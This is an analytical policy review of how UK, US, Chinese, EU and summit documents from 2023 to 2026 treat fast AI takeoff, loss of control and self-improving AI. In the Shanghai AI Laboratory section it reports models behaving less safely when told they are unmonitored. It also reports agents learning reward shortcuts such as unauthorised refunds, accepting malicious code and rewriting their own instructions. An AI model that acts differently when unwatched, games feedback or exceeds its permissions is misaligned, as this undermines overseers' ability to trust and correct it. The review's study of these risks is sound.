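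The wording raises a further problem. The committee did not define its terms beside the judgement, but all of them are steps on the UK's probability yardstick:

| The committee's wording | Meaning on the yardstick | Implied chance of an existential disaster |
|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" not within three years | 95% or more | 5% or less by early 2027 |
| "Highly likely" not within ten years | 80–90% | 10–20% by early 2034 |
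| "Remote chance" of materialising | Up to 5% | 5% or less, with no date |

The last two rows contradict each other, because an event cannot be more likely within ten years than it is overall. A 10–20% chance of a global threat to human life would also be an extraordinary estimate for a parliamentary committee, and hard to reconcile with its executive summary, which dismisses concerns about existential risk as "exaggerated". The committee almost certainly used the words in their everyday sense, but a civil servant trained on the yardstick would read them differently.

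Its survey evidence suggests a lower figure. If human-level AI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2034, and a one-in-five chance of then causing an existential disaster before the decade is out, the overall chance is 2%. For the overall chance to reach even 10%, human-level AI would have to be certain to cause such a disaster if it arrived.

That one-in-five figure is invented, and it would depend heavily on takeoff speed. If human-level AI arrived in 2032, there would be little time for an existential disaster by 2034 if the AI took decades to become much more capable, but plenty if it automated research and became superintelligent within a year. The committee had already written that AI might speed up the building of AI, but it does not return to the subject when it discusses existential risk. In its baseline scenario, societies gradually integrate very intelligent AI into important systems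 and then lose control.

#### Interests on both sides

The committee worried about regulatory capture, in which companies gain too much influence over the rules meant to restrain them. It had heard that the people dominating the debate on AI safety were focused on catastrophic risk and had often built the models themselves. Large companies could benefit if fear of distant dangers led to rules that kept smaller rivals out.

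That is a fair reason to examine warnings carefully, but doubters had interests too. Blunsom worked for a company that builds language models, and Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that warned the committee about "speculative claims of AI risk", invests in AI companies. The committee acknowledged that organisations might have reasons to exaggerate or play down the risks. It also thought the government had gone too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes safety and should pay more attention to economic opportunity. This view may explain why the committee's summary is much more dismissive than its discussion of the evidence.

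#### How the three-year window looks now

The period covered by the committee's two judgements ends in February 2027. By late 2026, there had been no existential disaster and no AI catastrophe on the scale that the committee considered not likely. Both judgements will prove correct unless one of these events occurs in the remaining weeks.

This is weak evidence of how good the reasoning was, because someone who had put the chance of an existential disaster by 2027 at 20% would still have expected none. The committee's reasons are more informative, and some of them now look weaker than they did at the time.

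- **Long-term planning.** The committee described models that struggled with tasks of several steps. By 2026 AI systems could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours about half the time, and could carry out long simulated attacks on company networks. This is still far from the planning that Russell thought AI would need to overcome human resistance.
- **Autonomous cyber activity.** The committee wrote that agents able to roam the internet and carry out sophisticated attacks did not exist. In 2026 agents in one of AISI's own routine tests took unauthorised action against real organisations.
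- **AI that builds AI.** The committee thought some automation of model development might occur. At the leading companies AI now writes most new code and runs many of the experiments.

Its more ordinary forecasts fit what happened. It predicted that new models could surpass those of early 2024, that training costs could reach $600 million to $3 billion, and that open models would improve without overtaking the best closed ones. However, the cost of the newest training runs is uncertain.

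A committee could still conclude in late 2026 that existential disaster is very unlikely within three years, but it would need a better argument than that AI lacks basic abilities. The 2024 committee had hoped that concern about existential risk would decline as people understood the technology better and developers behaved more responsibly, but concern grew instead.

### Peers and the Joint Committee on Human Rights

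When the House of Lords debated the Communications and Digital Committee's report on large language models and generative AI in November 2024, Lord Strasburger praised its thoroughness but said he was deeply worried about "the breakneck pace at which this technology is being developed", with almost no serious attempt outside the EU to regulate it. The debate appears in Hansard as *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*.

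By January 2026, Parliament was debating superintelligence as a separate subject. On 8 January, Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a short debate by calling its arrival "the most pressing issue facing humanity" (Hansard, 2026). He based his question to the government on the MI5 director general's warning about AI that might evade human control, though the director general had not forecast superintelligence.

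Later that month, in Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a peer who co-chaired Parliament's all-party group on AI said that many experts thought AI could surpass people in every domain within five to ten years, and that nobody had a method for controlling such systems. No committee had tested this claim about expert opinion. The speech and the Lords report give very different impressions of how much time there is, though they do not strictly contradict each other, because superintelligence could arrive by 2034 without causing a disaster.

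In another exchange, in Hansard's *Superintelligent AI*, a peer quoted AISI on the possibility of a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". AISI had qualified this with the words "in a worst-case scenario", so the quotation is not evidence that AISI expected this outcome.

#### An inquiry into human rights

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, began examining AI in 2025. According to its inquiry page, UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, the committee set out to consider what regulation would protect human rights when people develop and use AI. It also discussed a forecast of AI progress, although the inquiry did not require one.

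At one session of the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, recursive self-improvement first came up in a question from the chair to Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who studies AI safety. The chair quoted Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could take off on its own and "redesign itself at an ever increasing rate", leaving humans behind because biological evolution is slow. The chair asked what this would mean for the human race.

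Hawking's phrase describes the fast case, in which each redesign comes sooner than the last. In the simple feedback model, AI that redesigns itself could also improve at a decreasing rate. A committee that starts from Hawking's version therefore assumes that improvement will speed up, and whether it will is the hardest question about takeoff.

Another witness, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, criticised the government for delaying its promised AI bill and for planning one that was too narrow. The government had said the bill would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's", so it was unlikely to apply to recent systems such as ChatGPT. That complaint is reasonable from a human rights perspective, because existing AI was already harming people. For addressing takeoff, though, a law about future models would be the obvious place for rules on automated research.

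In September 2026 the committee called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, in an announcement titled *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. Neither proposal depends on a particular takeoff speed. A week earlier, the government's *Artificial intelligence update* had listed no bill on frontier AI.

### The US commission that called for a race to AGI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on relations with China, but its commissioners are not members of Congress. On 19 November 2024, it called on Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its annual report, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology.

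Axios (2025) described the commission's annual report as a roadmap for Congress, and found broad bipartisan support for outcompeting China when neither Congress nor the Trump administration planned much AI regulation. But Congress is free to ignore the commission, so the recommendation is evidence only of what the commissioners wanted.

#### What the commission meant by AGI

According to MeriTalk, the commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains and said these would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. The first part of this definition describes human-level AI, where a takeoff begins, while the second describes AI well beyond that level. The definition leaves out the period in between, which might last months or decades and could be the most dangerous part of the takeoff.

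The recommendation sets no date for AGI and does not discuss whether AI would improve itself after reaching it. Yet the case for a race depends on whether it would, because a lead of a few months matters much more if automated research makes AI improve faster.

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit periods of rapid technological change have often been able to shift the global balance of power. His claim is true of some technologies, but it does not show that AGI is close or that a government programme would bring it sooner.

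#### The evidence and the criticism

The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports that the commission called the US and China "neck and neck". In the full sentence, the commission was describing critical and emerging technologies in general, and it said that the leader varies by technology. The statement is weak evidence about AGI, because it would still be true if China were ahead in batteries and well behind in frontier AI.

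A freelance journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter criticised the proposal the day it came out, saying it called for a militarised race to superintelligence on "threadbare evidence". This is a fair criticism of the published reasoning on AGI, but it does not prove that no race exists. The commission could have been right about China's intentions even though it supported its claim poorly.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project also has limits. The Washington Times (2024) described that project as a secret crash effort to develop the first nuclear bomb. Unlike a nuclear bomb, AI that matched the best human researchers might design better AI. That would make winning the race more valuable but leave the winner less time to make sure it could control what it had built. Secrecy would make this problem worse, since fewer outsiders could check the work.

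The commission and Cohen, in his example of the button on Mars, both described a race to AGI. The commission assumed that the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage over its rival, while Cohen told British MPs that AGI might kill everyone, including the winner. Better evidence about takeoff speed would not settle this disagreement, because they differ mainly over whether anyone could control AGI.

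### From testimony to findings and bills

The idea of recursive self-improvement has not moved steadily from witness testimony to committee findings and then into law. The Lords committee described AI building AI in its own words almost three years before AISI's directors warned the prime minister about it, but left the idea out of its conclusions. Two years later, the idea again reached a parliamentary committee through a quotation from Hawking.

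| When | Who raised AI that improves AI | In what form |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Nobody in the Commons committee's section on existential risk | – |
| February 2024 | The Lords communications committee | Two passages in its report, but no conclusion or recommendation on the subject |
| 2025–26 | The chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights | A question to a witness |
| June 2026 | The drafters of an amendment in the US House of Representatives | Proposed legislation |
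| November 2026 | Prime Minister Andy Burnham | Evidence to the Liaison Committee |

The American amendment is the clearest example of the idea appearing in legislative text, though it would not restrict automated research or require companies to report how much of it they do. The commission proposed in 2024 that the government acquire AGI as quickly as possible. The amendment would instead have officials first find out what highly capable AI might do.

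The Lords committee's request for warning indicators is still the most useful recommendation any of these committees made about takeoff. A government that knew which signs to look for could decide in advance how to respond to them. Without such indicators, people repeat the same argument about whether each new result is significant. A bill could require companies to report measures of research automation, such as the share of experiments that AI designs and runs without human direction. Parliament could pass it without agreeing on how fast a takeoff might be.

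## Chinese official and state-affiliated assessments

In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers nearly thirty risks and measures against them. One is that AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence, copies itself and competes with people for control. The framework gives no date or probability for this. Some readers take the passage as a sign that Beijing is worried about runaway AI, while others see it as a minor item in a policy that is mostly about economic development and control of online content.

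### Who speaks for Beijing

Chinese documents about AI differ greatly in authority, though they often share vocabulary and authors.

| Source | Examples | How far it speaks for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Party and state leaders | Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative; the State Council's "AI Plus" opinion | Fully: it states national policy |
| Regulators and standards bodies | The two versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework | Partly: a regulator oversaw the work, but the text is technical guidance |
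| State-backed laboratories and academies | The Shanghai AI Laboratory's test reports | Weakly: these are researchers' findings, which officials may use or ignore |
| Individual scientists and scholars | Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University | Not at all, though officials may listen to them |

Of these documents, the framework is the hardest to classify as official or state-affiliated. Lin (2025), writing in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, credited "the Chinese government" with drafting version 2.0 in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*. However, according to the official announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, China's computer emergency response centre organised research institutes and companies to write it, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).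 The result was a "technical document" of the standards committee TC260.

The CAC is China's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI, so its guidance matters. But the framework is not binding, as Sheehan and Singer (2025) note in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. The two, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, compare the framework to the US standards agency's voluntary risk guidance.

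Some documents with official-sounding titles have no official author. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), for instance, is by staff at Concordia AI, an independent social enterprise, and the AI developer Z.AI.

### Leaders' statements and national plans

Xi Jinping proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In a 2024 report, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, quoted the initiative's main line on risk, in which Xi called for preventing risks and constantly improving AI's safety, reliability, controllability (可控性) and fairness. Controllability in this sense is a quality that any AI system should have, including one that reads medical scans, so the line is compatible with any view of takeoff speed.

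China issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan (《人工智能全球治理行动计划》) in 2025. Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan University used it as the starting point for a July 2026 survey of AI governance worldwide. China has also used plainer language than the United States in its diplomacy, calling the two countries' talks an "AI Dialogue", while the American side calls them a "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

The State Council's "AI Plus" opinion of August 2025 promotes the use of AI throughout society. In a January 2026 report, CAICT described the policy as a "flywheel" (飞轮), in which innovation leads to applications, which lead to more innovation. CAICT added that industry could develop well only with a "safety core" inside the flywheel.

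CAICT's flywheel is a feedback loop that depends on factories, hospitals and offices adopting AI, which takes years. Most arguments for a fast takeoff rely instead on recursive self-improvement, which could happen inside a single company. An official who thinks of AI progress in CAICT's terms would expect it to build up gradually, with visible effects on the economy along the way.

### The two versions of the governance framework

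TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists runaway AI as its last risk, under "ethical risks", after discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order. It says that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from people.

It recommended a much more modest technical countermeasure, which was to have efficient emergency controls for AI systems in key sectors such as government departments and critical infrastructure. These controls could help if a system running a power grid malfunctioned, but they would do little about a system that escaped from its developer's laboratory, because the measure covers only AI used by certain organisations.

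Version 2.0 goes further. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), gives that version's wording on loss of control in Chinese and English.

| | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control (失控, *shīkòng*) | One risk, last on the list | Still a risk, and now also part of a governing principle: "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控) |
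| Self-replication (自我复制, *zìwǒ fùzhì*) | One of several things AI might do | The same |
| Sudden leap (跃迁, *yuèqiàn*) | Not in the passage, which mentions only the "fast development" of AI | AI may make sudden leaps in intelligence that exceed expectations |
| Measures | Emergency controls in key sectors | Human control at critical stages, circuit breakers, "one-click control" and regular testing by developers |
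| Timing | "In the future" | "In the future" (未来) |

Both versions present runaway AI as conceivable. Neither calls it near, and neither puts it so far off that it can wait.

#### What the Chinese wording adds

The Chinese text of version 2.0 uses the hedge 不排除 (*bù páichú*), "it is not ruled out", where the English version has "may". Jiang (2025) translated the phrase more literally as "it cannot be excluded" in the China Daily article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*. The difference is small, but "may" sounds a little more like a forecast. The Chinese phrase, like the UK Government Office for Science's "insufficient evidence to rule out" in 2023, gives little indication of likelihood.

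The English version also makes a stronger causal claim than the Chinese. In the English, leaps in intelligence come before the other developments, "enabling" AI to acquire resources and copy itself. The Chinese sentence lists the leap, the resources, the copying and the self-awareness without a word for "enabling". A reader of the English could easily mistake the list for a theory of how a takeoff would unfold.

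Chinese officials have a familiar vocabulary for sudden progress, so calling an advance in AI a "leap" does not commit them to predicting an intelligence explosion. CAICT opened both of its reports by saying that technological leaps (技术跃迁) bring both benefits and risks. In an undated draft on global AI governance, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and Alibaba used the same word for the move from narrow AI to general AI. They also wrote that AI was approaching the point where quantitative change becomes qualitative change, a standard idea in Marxist philosophy.

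The term 失控 ("loss of control") needs similar care. Version 2.0 also uses it for loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, where the fear is that terrorists could learn from AI how to build them. Counting how often the word appears therefore overstates how much of the framework is about AI escaping human control. In his Tsinghua glossary, the legal scholar Li Qiang found no established Chinese definition of the term for AI. He proposed that it mean that the system does not operate as people intended, or that people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene.

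His definition is better than the framework's own description because it leaves out self-awareness. The passage's heading in version 2.0 refers to the awakening of "self-awareness" (“自我意识”觉醒), which makes the danger sound like science fiction. An AI system can pursue the wrong goal or resist being switched off without being conscious.

#### What might cause a leap

The passage on leaps does not mention AI research automation or any other cause. According to Jiang, the preface to version 2.0 attributes the update to breakthroughs "beyond expectation" in the previous year, such as reasoning models and small, efficient open-source models. People made those breakthroughs, and the drafters used much the same phrase for the leaps they feared, so they may have imagined a larger surprise of the same kind. If so, the passage is about sudden progress but not recursive self-improvement.

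#### From guidance to standards

The framework matters partly because TC260 also writes technical standards. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, it published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement the framework. By October, some of those standards, which cover the labelling of AI-generated content, were in force. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn the framework into binding standards much faster than the United States would.

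The English part of the Tsinghua glossary states that developers "will be required" to test regularly whether a model might escape control. The Chinese part states only that developers test regularly (开发者定期进行测试), and a non-binding document could not impose a requirement anyway.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and tests

In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a risk management framework for frontier AI with Concordia AI, and then tested models against it. The framework uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines to mark intolerable risks. Developers can release a model in the green zone with routine monitoring, but a model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards, and a model in the red zone should not be developed or deployed further until its risks are under control. These are recommendations, since the laboratory is not a regulator.

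Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) reports the first results, covering 18 American, Chinese and European models. The testers relied partly on evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute. No model crossed a red line. On self-replication, most models were in the green zone, but several reasoning models were in the yellow zone.

Two months later, version 2.0 of the governance framework presented self-replication as something AI might do in the future, although a state-backed laboratory had already put some existing models in its early-warning zone for that ability. Success in a test is not the same as replication in real conditions, but the framework could have described self-replication as a measurable ability instead of listing it beside self-awareness.

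#### "Uncontrolled AI R&D" is about deception

No model crossed even the yellow line on "uncontrolled AI R&D", one of the laboratory's seven risk areas. The laboratory defined this risk as a model that appears to accept its developers' goals while secretly pursuing others, and tested whether models behaved less safely when told that nobody was monitoring them. The result therefore does not show how close AI was to automating AI research.

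DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, failed 13% of the safety tests when it was told it was being monitored and 35% when it was told it was not. No other model's failure rate rose by more than three percentage points.

This is useful evidence about whether companies could trust AI to help with their research, but a model could pass all these tests and still automate most of the work, or fail them and be useless as a researcher. The yellow line is therefore not a threshold for research automation, and the result is compatible with any takeoff speed.

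#### Agents that change themselves

The laboratory's next report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), came closer to self-improvement by studying what it called "misevolution", in which AI agents gradually become less safe as they build up their own memories and tools. The underlying model stays the same, but the agent keeps records of what worked before and writes or downloads programs to reuse.

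In simulated customer service, ten of the eleven models gave unsafe responses in no more than 10% of cases before they had such memories, and in at least 90% afterwards. They had learned shortcuts that earned good feedback, such as offering unauthorised refunds. The eleventh model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed no change. When agents looked for outside software to use, all eleven models accepted malicious code in more than 80% of cases.

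Simple safety reminders helped some models much more than others. They cut Gemini 3 Pro's acceptance of malicious code from 95% to 3% but made no difference to a ByteDance model. The memory experiment had only 40 cases across four fields, so the exact percentages mean little. The general finding is more convincing because it was so consistent.

In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Agents built on stronger models tended to rewrite the file containing their own core instructions, while those built on weaker models mostly left it alone. When the team gave four models one of the rewritten files, all four became harder to trick, possibly because so many of the Moltbook posts were about security. But the test used only 30 attacks, and two of the models resisted just one more than before.

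The agents' behaviour shows that an AI system can change itself in ways its developers did not intend, long before it could design a successor. This is not recursive self-improvement as usually understood, because the agents did not build better models, and nothing suggests that one change made the next come sooner. If companies let similar agents run their research, the same habit of learning shortcuts could lead them to favour experiments that score well over informative ones.

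Like the OECD, Liu and colleagues used a seven-month doubling time for METR's time horizon, although METR had since reported a faster trend. They cited this growth as a reason to test for "sudden, qualitative shifts" in how models behave.

A second state-backed group has begun to assess frontier risks. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes mainly from researchers at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

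### Individual scientists and scholars

Some prominent Chinese scientists have been much blunter than any of these institutions. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, warned of an "irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Its co-authors include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and two other Tsinghua professors, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan. Xue heads the institute that wrote the draft with Alibaba, so people with these worries also work on proposals for Chinese policy.

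Discussion of potential AI disasters is acceptable inside the Communist Party's own academy too. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, argued in 2025 that China should design its safety rules to prevent an AI equivalent of Chernobyl. Weng's proposals include safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. The article expresses Weng's own opinion and does not represent the party's position.

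Weng starts from "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), an official phrase for preparing for the worst. This approach could explain why version 2.0 includes a sudden leap. Officials who follow it plan even for disasters they consider very unlikely, so including the leap shows only that they think it would be bad enough to prepare for.

### Does Beijing take runaway AI seriously?

The first version of the framework put preventing loss of control at the end of a list. Version 2.0 made it a governing principle and included an appendix that puts human control first. The framework also refers to risks that threaten "human survival and development" (人类生存发展). Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an official commentary that version 2.0 had brought existential risks from AI into policy considerations. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new emphasis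 on keeping AI under human control a "major leap" in the thinking behind the framework. The CAC published Wang's commentary on its website, which suggests that it was comfortable with this reading, though commentators writing there are unlikely to play down the importance of an official document.

The party also has its own reason to worry because, as Sheehan and Singer observe, an AI system that escaped human control would escape the party's control as well.

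Sheehan and Singer conclude that the text is meant mainly for a domestic audience, although TC260 wrote version 1.0 partly to carry out Xi's international initiative and both versions came with an official English translation. The CAC released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before the UN General Assembly, where China presented a different initiative about spreading the use of AI. TC260 had already used version 1.0 to write standards for Chinese companies. A mainly domestic audience makes it more likely that the text reflects what its authors think.

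The argument that the passages are marginal is based on what the government does. China has written its binding AI rules so far mainly to control politically sensitive content, and Sheehan and Singer do not expect that to change. They judge that Beijing gives more weight to development than to risk, in both words and practice, and that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lags behind the American one. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports intense debate among academics but little sign that the debate influences policymaking. It also notes that the CAC has been in no hurry to issue new binding laws since its rules on generative AI.

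The evidence suggests that loss of control became a recognised concern among Chinese regulators and their technical advisers between 2024 and 2025, but did not change the government's main priorities. It suggests much less about takeoff, because neither version of the framework contains an assessment of how fast AI will improve. Beijing's enthusiasm for applications could mean either that officials expect gradual progress, or that they expect rapid progress and do not want to fall behind.

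The grading system in version 2.0 may become a better indicator than any of these passages. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the grading system sorts risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use an AI system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the grading system into a formal standard. The model that matters most for takeoff is one that a company uses only for its own research. It would have few users and no public application, so its grade would depend almost entirely on how the standard measures intelligence. If TC260 counted the ability to do AI research as grounds for the highest level, that would be strong evidence that Chinese regulators take self-improving AI seriously.

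## How official wording changed from 2023 to 2026

Official documents from 2026 contain far more about self-improving AI and superintelligence than those from 2023, but this change only partly supports the conclusion that governments now expect a faster takeoff. Scientists and technical staff became more specific about how AI might speed up its own development. However, the declarations that governments negotiated with each other became vaguer, and the US government made "Super Intelligence" its official name for all AI.

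### Four summit declarations

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, also refers to AI's "rapid and uncertain rate of change" and to "unintended issues of control". This was strong language for a document that both the United States and China accepted. The declaration does not mention AI that improves AI, although the British hosts had published a paragraph on the subject a week earlier.

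The most specific summit text came from Seoul six months later. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative recognised that AI could pose severe risks by evading human oversight, or through "autonomous replication and adaptation" without human approval. China did not sign. The reference to adaptation was the closest any summit came to discussing self-improvement, because a system that adapts itself might become more capable. However, "adaptation" could also mean getting round a security measure, and the ministers did not connect it to AI research or to the speed of progress.

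They planned to identify thresholds at which risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. The statement from that summit, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (February 2025), contains no thresholds. Its signatories called the "rapid development" of AI a "major paradigm shift" and then turned to digital divides, energy and jobs. They praised the earlier summits' work on safety but added nothing about catastrophic harm or loss of control. China signed, but the United States and the UK did not, as Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) reported.

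In New Delhi a year later, governments wrote that the advent of AI "marks an inflection point in the trajectory of technological evolution". This describes AI's place in the history of technology rather than a change in AI's own pace, so it is not a statement about takeoff. Fortune (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, adopted the declaration, while Vikaspedia (2026) gives the number as 91.

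Governments' wording on the need to understand AI risks softened between Bletchley in 2023 and New Delhi in 2026. At Bletchley, they affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and of ways to address them was "especially urgent". In the New Delhi text, which NewsX (2026) printed in full, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The drafters seem to have kept the old phrase but replaced "risks" with "security aspects" and "urgent" with "important".

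None of the four summits addressed the central question about takeoff, whether progress will speed up. "Rapid" progress could continue at a constant speed. The negotiators applied "accelerate" and related words instead to investment at Bletchley, the science of AI safety in Seoul, development goals in Paris and the adoption of AI in New Delhi.

#### Why the declarations weakened

American resistance partly explains the change. In New Delhi the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, spoke about "the rejection of global governance", according to The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). But the Paris statement was already weak, and the United States did not sign it. The hosts' priorities probably mattered too. France and India co-chaired the Paris summit, India hosted the next one, and both summits focused on spreading the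 benefits of AI. The number of signatories also grew from 29 to about 90, which made strong wording harder to agree on.

It is much less likely that governments' concern about the pace of AI had declined. The UK endorsed the New Delhi text in February 2026, and nine months later its prime minister read MPs a warning that AI capabilities could outpace human control. Omissions from a joint declaration are therefore poor evidence of what the governments endorsing it believe.

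The scientific advice prepared for the summits became more specific over the same period. In Seoul, ministers welcomed the interim International AI Safety Report and looked forward to the full version. The signatories in Paris and New Delhi did not mention the report, though a new edition had been prepared for each summit. The New Delhi edition described it as plausible that automating AI research would drive a dramatic acceleration.

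### The EU's code of practice

In July 2025 the European Commission released the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The code is voluntary, but as CSET explains, developers can use it to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The code lists loss of control as one of four risks that participating companies must always consider for models that pose systemic risk. It says this risk may emerge from "self-improvement", or from a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models", among other causes.

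Samwald and colleagues distinguish the ability to self-improve from the ability to "automate AI research and development" in a separate list of 14 capabilities that could be sources of risk. The distinction is useful because a model could do most of a company's research without ever changing itself, while an agent that rewrites its own instructions may be useless for research. But they define neither ability, although their glossary covers terms such as "deception" and "scaling law". Companies that already disagree about what "recursive self-improvement" means will have to decide for themselves what counts as either ability.

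The EU's use of these terms does not show that it expects AI to improve itself. The phrase "may emerge" gives no likelihood, and the drafters invoke the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess.

Under the code's most useful provision for judging takeoff speed, companies estimate, for each risk that has tiers, when they will have a model above the highest tier they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but they have to explain their assumptions. The EU's AI Office receives an unredacted copy. Each company defines its own tiers, so two companies' dates may refer to very different abilities. Still, the regulator would have forecasts from people who can see unreleased systems, and none of the summits had asked for such forecasts.

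Companies must also reassess their safety framework if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate, for example because a change in how they develop models could make the risks unacceptable. A move to automated research might be such a change, even if the company had not released anything new.

### "Super Intelligence" in Washington

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered US government agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces in full, uses the new term for exactly the same technologies that US law calls "artificial intelligence", including limited systems and not only AI far beyond human ability. It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition that better reflects the abilities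 of current systems.

Trump wrote in the order that the new name better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". A week earlier he had told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The White House added in a fact sheet that the old name wrongly implied that AI merely imitates or automates human intelligence. Hindustan Times described the aim as improving the technology's public image, and cited a poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails. None of these explanations includes a forecast that AI will improve itself or overtake people.

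The renaming makes it harder to study official opinion by counting words. For example, the White House has already used "Super Intelligence" to describe America.gov, a website where people can ask about government services and eventually renew their passports.

#### The White House accord

On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of oversight. Companies monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor also assesses them, and a committee of the company's board supervises the process. The accord is voluntary, but the signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

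*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That fairly describes the politics, but the accord is more concrete on controlling AI than anything agreed in Paris or New Delhi. For example, companies promise to prevent their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways and to monitor models during training, when outsiders cannot yet test them.

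None of the commitments that IANS lists concerns AI research automation or the pace of progress. The US government had adopted a word for the possible result of a takeoff, but had apparently stopped mentioning the process that might cause one, which President Biden's 2024 memorandum had covered.

Trump implied that a small lead could be decisive. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said at the signing, adding that there would probably be no second place. A fast takeoff is one reason this might be true, but he did not give that reason.

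#### One dialogue with two names

The American name for the US-China talks, "Super Intelligence Dialogue", also follows the term Trump has promoted. American officials would now use that term for talks about any kind of AI, so its contrast with China's plainer "AI Dialogue" does not show that Washington expects a faster takeoff than Beijing.

### The renamed institutes

After the Bletchley summit, the UK government said in a statement to Parliament that it had launched "the world's first AI Safety Institute" to test models and research AI safety. It became the AI Security Institute in 2025. Although "security" usually suggests protection against hostile people, while "safety" also covers accidents, the institute's later work does not suggest less interest in AI that escapes control without anyone intending it. The institute published results on self-replication in December 2025, and its letter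 of November 2026 was mainly about people losing the ability to oversee AI.

The American institute also had "safety" in its name at first. Its current name, which WSOC-TV reported in November 2026, ends in "Super Intelligence", but Trump's order uses that term for all kinds of AI.

### The wording by date

The last column shows whether the authors discussed AI improving AI and, if so, whether they described it as possible, likely or under way.

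| Date | Document | Words for fast progress | AI improving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2023 | Commons science committee's interim report | – | Not in the section on existential risk |
| Oct 2023 | UK discussion paper | Rapid improvement | Under way in part; a large speed-up possible |
| Oct 2023 | UK scenarios for 2030 | A surprise leap | Possible |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | "Rapid and uncertain rate of change" | Not mentioned |
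| Feb 2024 | Lords report on language models | Game-changing leaps | Possible |
| May 2024 | International report, interim | Slow to extremely rapid | Not in the summary |
| May 2024 | Seoul statements | "Rapid advancements" | Not mentioned, apart from "adaptation" |
| Sep 2024 | Chinese framework 1.0 | "Fast development" | Not mentioned, apart from self-copying |
| Oct 2024 | US national security memorandum | – | A key concern; no likelihood |
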